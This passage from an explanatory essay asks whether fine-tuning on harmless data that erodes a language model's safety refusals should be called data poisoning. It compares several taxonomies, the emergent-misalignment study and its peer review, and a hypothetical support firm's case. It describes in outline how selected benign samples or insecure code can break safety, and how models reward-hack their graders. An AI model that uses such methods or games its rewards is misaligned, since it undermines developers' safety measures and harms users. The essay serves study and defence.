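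A limit on the share of corrupted examples makes more sense for flawed data, since an auditor can count insecure code samples. But models trained on the same share of flawed examples can behave very differently, as the experiments with code and health advice showed. A firm would learn more from a limit on how much the model's behaviour can change on harmful requests. This limit would apply to both attacks and accidents, without anyone having to decide which examples were corrupted.

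Barreno and colleagues warn that making a learner more robust to attacks generally makes it less effective on average. A firm that faces only honest mistakes could lose useful data if it removes every unusual-looking transcript to guard against attacks.

### Poisoning as something an adversary does

Vassilev and colleagues state the strict reading most clearly. In their definition of data poisoning, an adversary "controls" part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples. They acknowledge that design and implementation flaws can make AI systems fail without an attack, but they exclude these failures from their taxonomy.

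This is a sensible boundary for a guide to attacks. The guide classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the support firm, an investigator could fill in the system and the stage, but would leave goals and knowledge blank and could list only the firm's own capabilities.

The strict reading doesn't require a malicious adversary. Vassilev and colleagues apply the term "data poisoning tools" to software that lets artists alter their images to protect their copyright. The artists may have a good reason, but they do intend to interfere with training, whereas the support firm did not.

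The closest entry to the firm's case is "fine-tuning circumvention", which the glossary defines as fine-tuning to remove refusals or other safety measures built into a model. Many harmless datasets have this effect, but the words "to remove" make purpose part of the definition. It would therefore cover a customer who set out to train away refusals but not a firm that wanted a friendlier tone.

The strict reading has a practical weakness, because a company that used the NIST taxonomy as its only checklist would find no entry for the damage it is most likely to cause itself. Vassilev and colleagues don't offer the taxonomy as a complete guide to safety. They say resistance to attacks may matter for AI safety, but researchers still need to work out how the two fields relate.

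### The unintentional attacker

Alam and colleagues apply the term "attacker" even to people who mean no harm. Their "unintentional attacker" is a user or provider who accidentally weakens the safeguards of a safety-aligned image generator by fine-tuning it on strictly harmless data. This person doesn't want to bring back harmful content and doesn't know what the safety method removed.

Alam and colleagues also require that the dataset contain no harmful content, that it consist of benign or specialised samples, and that the training use a standard supervised objective. They thus remove the hostile motive from the threat model but keep the capability.

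Treating a careless user as an unintentional attacker lets researchers put accidents and attacks in the same series of tests. In earlier work that Alam and colleagues cite, the attacker knew which concepts a developer had removed and chose harmless-looking images to revive them. Alam and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows this. Withstanding an unintentional attacker is a minimum standard for a safety method. If the method fails against someone who isn't trying to break it, it should also fail against a deliberate attacker with the same access, who can copy what the careless user did.

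Their definition is harder to apply than it looks, because it requires the harmless data to be unrelated to the removed content. Their everyday example is a model that a developer has trained not to produce nudity and that someone later fine-tunes on classical sculpture or beach photographs. Such images can be harmless and still be related to nudity.

Requiring the data to be strictly harmless also excludes insecure code and bad medical advice, so the term suits the support firm's transcripts but not most of the data behind emergent misalignment. "Attacker" could also mislead a firm's customers or regulators, who would expect there to be an opponent.

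### Separate categories for accidents

Siva Kumar and colleagues distinguish intentional failures, in which an active adversary subverts the system to reach a goal, from unintentional failures, in which the system produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. Poisoning is one of the 11 intentional failures they list, and reward hacking is one of the six unintentional ones.

"Formally correct" describes the support firm's problem well. The fine-tuned model achieved a low loss on the transcripts, which was the training objective, but became unsafe on requests that the objective didn't cover. The separation also avoids implying that the firm attacked its own model.

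However, none of the six unintentional failures is damage from fine-tuning data. They include side effects, distributional shifts, naturally occurring inputs that confuse a system, common corruptions such as blurred images, and incomplete testing. Distributional shift is fairly close, since the fine-tuned model fails on requests unlike its training data, but the original model refused those same requests. Incomplete testing may be the closest entry, but it explains why the firm missed the problem, not how it arose.

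Listing accidents and attacks separately can also hide what they have in common. One of the poisoning examples is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot on Twitter that learned from its conversations and began to produce offensive messages after users fed it tainted ones. Those users were authorised to talk to the bot, and Siva Kumar and colleagues say poisoning need not involve unauthorised access. A company that trains on user feedback could collect similar messages from people who were joking, or who didn't know the bot would learn from them.

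Avižienis and colleagues avoid this problem by classifying the cause separately from its effects. In their scheme, a malicious fault and a non-malicious one can produce the same error in a system and the same failure for its users. An investigator can then record what went wrong without first deciding whether anyone intended it.

### The exchange over poisoning and misgeneralisation

In the *Peer Review File* from *Nature*'s review of the insecure-code experiment, a referee who supported publication found it "very unclear" how emergent misalignment relates to data poisoning and goal misgeneralisation. In goal misgeneralisation, a system learns a goal that fits its training but leads it to do the wrong thing in new situations. The referee thought almost any misaligned goal could count as emergent misalignment, and asked whether most fine-tuning attacks would too.

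Betley and colleagues answered that earlier attacks generalised more narrowly. A model trained to comply with some harmful requests also complies with similar ones, whereas their models misbehaved on subjects unrelated to the training data. They agreed that goal misgeneralisation is related, since both involve unexpected behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but they saw little sign that their models had goals. The referee accepted this part of the answer.

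The other main referee did not, and kept comparing the effect to goal misgeneralisation under adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause errors. Betley and colleagues replied that they hadn't designed their test questions to make the models fail, and that most research on goal misgeneralisation used models very different from language models.

The breadth of the misbehaviour can distinguish emergent misalignment from earlier poisoning results, but it doesn't show whether anyone poisoned the data. "Emergent misalignment" describes an effect, while "poisoning" in the strict sense describes how the data got there. Either a saboteur who poisons a dataset or a careless team could cause emergent misalignment.

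Betley and colleagues used the terms in much this way. The threats they listed as relevant to their work included "purposeful data poisoning", malicious fine-tuning by users, and "accidental data poisoning", for example from a faulty model's output. The supportive referee observed that insecure code often arises naturally, unlike most inputs researchers use for poisoning. "Accidental poisoning" therefore fits flawed data more clearly than it fits the support transcripts, in which no answer is wrong.

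### Two identical files

Suppose a saboteur wants to weaken the firm's model and uploads a file identical to the firm's own transcripts. If the training settings and random choices are also the same, the two runs produce the same model:

$$X_{\text{saboteur}} = X_{\text{firm}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad H(X_{\text{saboteur}}) = H(X_{\text{firm}})$$

*Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* shows that an attacker can damage a model's safety without writing anything harmful, by selecting harmless examples that have this effect when used for fine-tuning.

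Any test of the file or the model gives the same result with or without a poisoner, including measurements of refusal rates, gradients and activations. The two cases differ only in who supplied the file and why.

Under the strict reading, the saboteur poisoned the model and the firm did not. The distinction is coherent because people often name events by their causes. Arson and an electrical fire, for example, can do the same damage to a house. Under this reading, however, nobody can establish poisoning by examining the model. An investigator would need upload records, messages or a confession.

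The narrower definition from 2012 requires "specially crafted" training points. The saboteur only reused transcripts that honest staff had written, so neither file would be poison unless selecting data counts as crafting it.

The example favours the extended reading when the question is whether a model can withstand a given file. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite a similar argument about self-driving cars, that a stop sign blown down by the wind is a more realistic problem than one altered by an attacker. Engineers have to make the car safe in either case.

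Provenance does matter for predicting what happens next. Suppose the weakened model answers 11% of harmful requests. If the firm's ordinary customers send 100 such requests a month, they get about 11 harmful answers. A saboteur who knows about the weakness might send 5,000 and get about 550. The difference comes from the evaluation distribution $P_E$, since the training data and model are the same. The saboteur may also upload something else after the firm repairs the model.

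### Research datasets and reward hacking

The insecure-code dataset is hard to classify as either an attack or an accident. Betley and colleagues deliberately built it from flawed answers and removed comments and other clues to the flaws, but they were training models for research and had no victim to deceive. Researchers who now repeat the experiment usually expect and want the misalignment. Someone who slipped the same public dataset into a company's training data would be poisoning that data. Crafting data, intending an effect and meaning harm are therefore separate things, although a typical poisoning attack combines all three.

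Reward hacking raises a different problem because the model produces its own bad examples. Siva Kumar and colleagues list reward hacking as an unintentional failure, but the developer chose the grader and so had some influence over what the model would learn.

Reward hacking also involves something like the adaptation that was missing from the firm's accident. If the developer fixes one flaw in the grader, further training may reinforce a way to exploit another. Nobody intends this, but training for higher rewards can uncover weaknesses much as an attacker would. Worst-case testing of the grader is therefore worthwhile even when everyone involved is honest.

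Applied to five cases, the three schemes give different answers:

| Source of the damage | Vassilev and colleagues | Alam and colleagues | Siva Kumar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own harmless transcripts | Out of scope | Unintentional attack | Unintentional, but no matching entry |
| The same file from a saboteur | Data poisoning | Deliberate attack | Intentional |
| Insecure code that a team overlooked | Out of scope | Not covered, because the data is flawed | Unintentional, but no matching entry |
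| Insecure code that researchers made for a study | No clear adversary | Not covered | Neither definition fits well |
| Reward hacks from the model's own training | Out of scope | Not covered | Unintentional, under reward hacking |

### What the label changes in practice

The choice of term can decide who deals with a problem. Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft used their taxonomy to change how its engineers build machine learning systems, giving the engineers a threat model to consult before release and security staff a standard process for classifying vulnerabilities. They had also noticed that software developers and lawyers tended to mistake machine learning failures for familiar software attacks, such as data theft. A firm that calls its own accident an attack could encourage the same mistake and send its security team to look for an intruder.

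Whether flawed data is labelled poisoning may matter little for filtering. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that publishers of training data provide cryptographic hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents. Developers who download the data can recalculate the hashes to check whether it has changed, for example because an attacker bought an abandoned web domain and replaced its pages. But identical files have identical hashes, so both the firm's transcripts and the saboteur's copy would pass this check. A filter that measures each example's effect on the model would also treat the two files alike, but it could detect the damage.

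Whether there is a poisoner affects how long a filter remains useful and how openly a firm can discuss it. Barreno and colleagues suggest limiting what attackers can learn about the training data and procedure, but secrecy doesn't protect against honest mistakes. A firm that found that a public dataset of harmless examples damaged safety could help others by naming it, but that would also help attackers.

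Monitoring depends more on motive. After an accident, the firm can keep to its ordinary test plan. If it suspects sabotage, it should also look for unusual uploads and for users who seem to know which requests the model will answer. Vassilev and colleagues suggest banning users whose intentions appear malicious, as one response to attacks through prompts. Banning would not help if the safety loss came from polite transcripts that a support worker wrote in good faith.

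An investigation should begin before anyone knows which label applies, because waiting for proof of sabotage would leave a damaged model in use. Without knowing anyone's motive, the firm can withdraw the model, preserve the training file and logs, and retrain without the suspect data to see whether the refusals return. Investigators can then find out who chose the file, whether that person knew its likely effect, and whether anyone exploited the weakness afterwards.

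Intent matters most in assigning responsibility. Siva Kumar and colleagues discuss a case in which an attacker plants malicious code in a model on a public repository and a developer unknowingly uses it. They leave open whether the attacker could face punishment under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, whether the repository failed in a duty of care, and whether the developer is liable to customers. The support transcripts involve no attacker, so the remaining questions concern the provider that offered fine-tuning and the firm that released the model.

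People could wrongly blame an outsider if the incident is called poisoning, or nobody if it is called an accident. Before Qi and colleagues published their results in October 2023, a firm could reasonably have said it had no warning that harmless data might weaken refusals. A firm that now releases a fine-tuned model without testing it would find that harder to argue.
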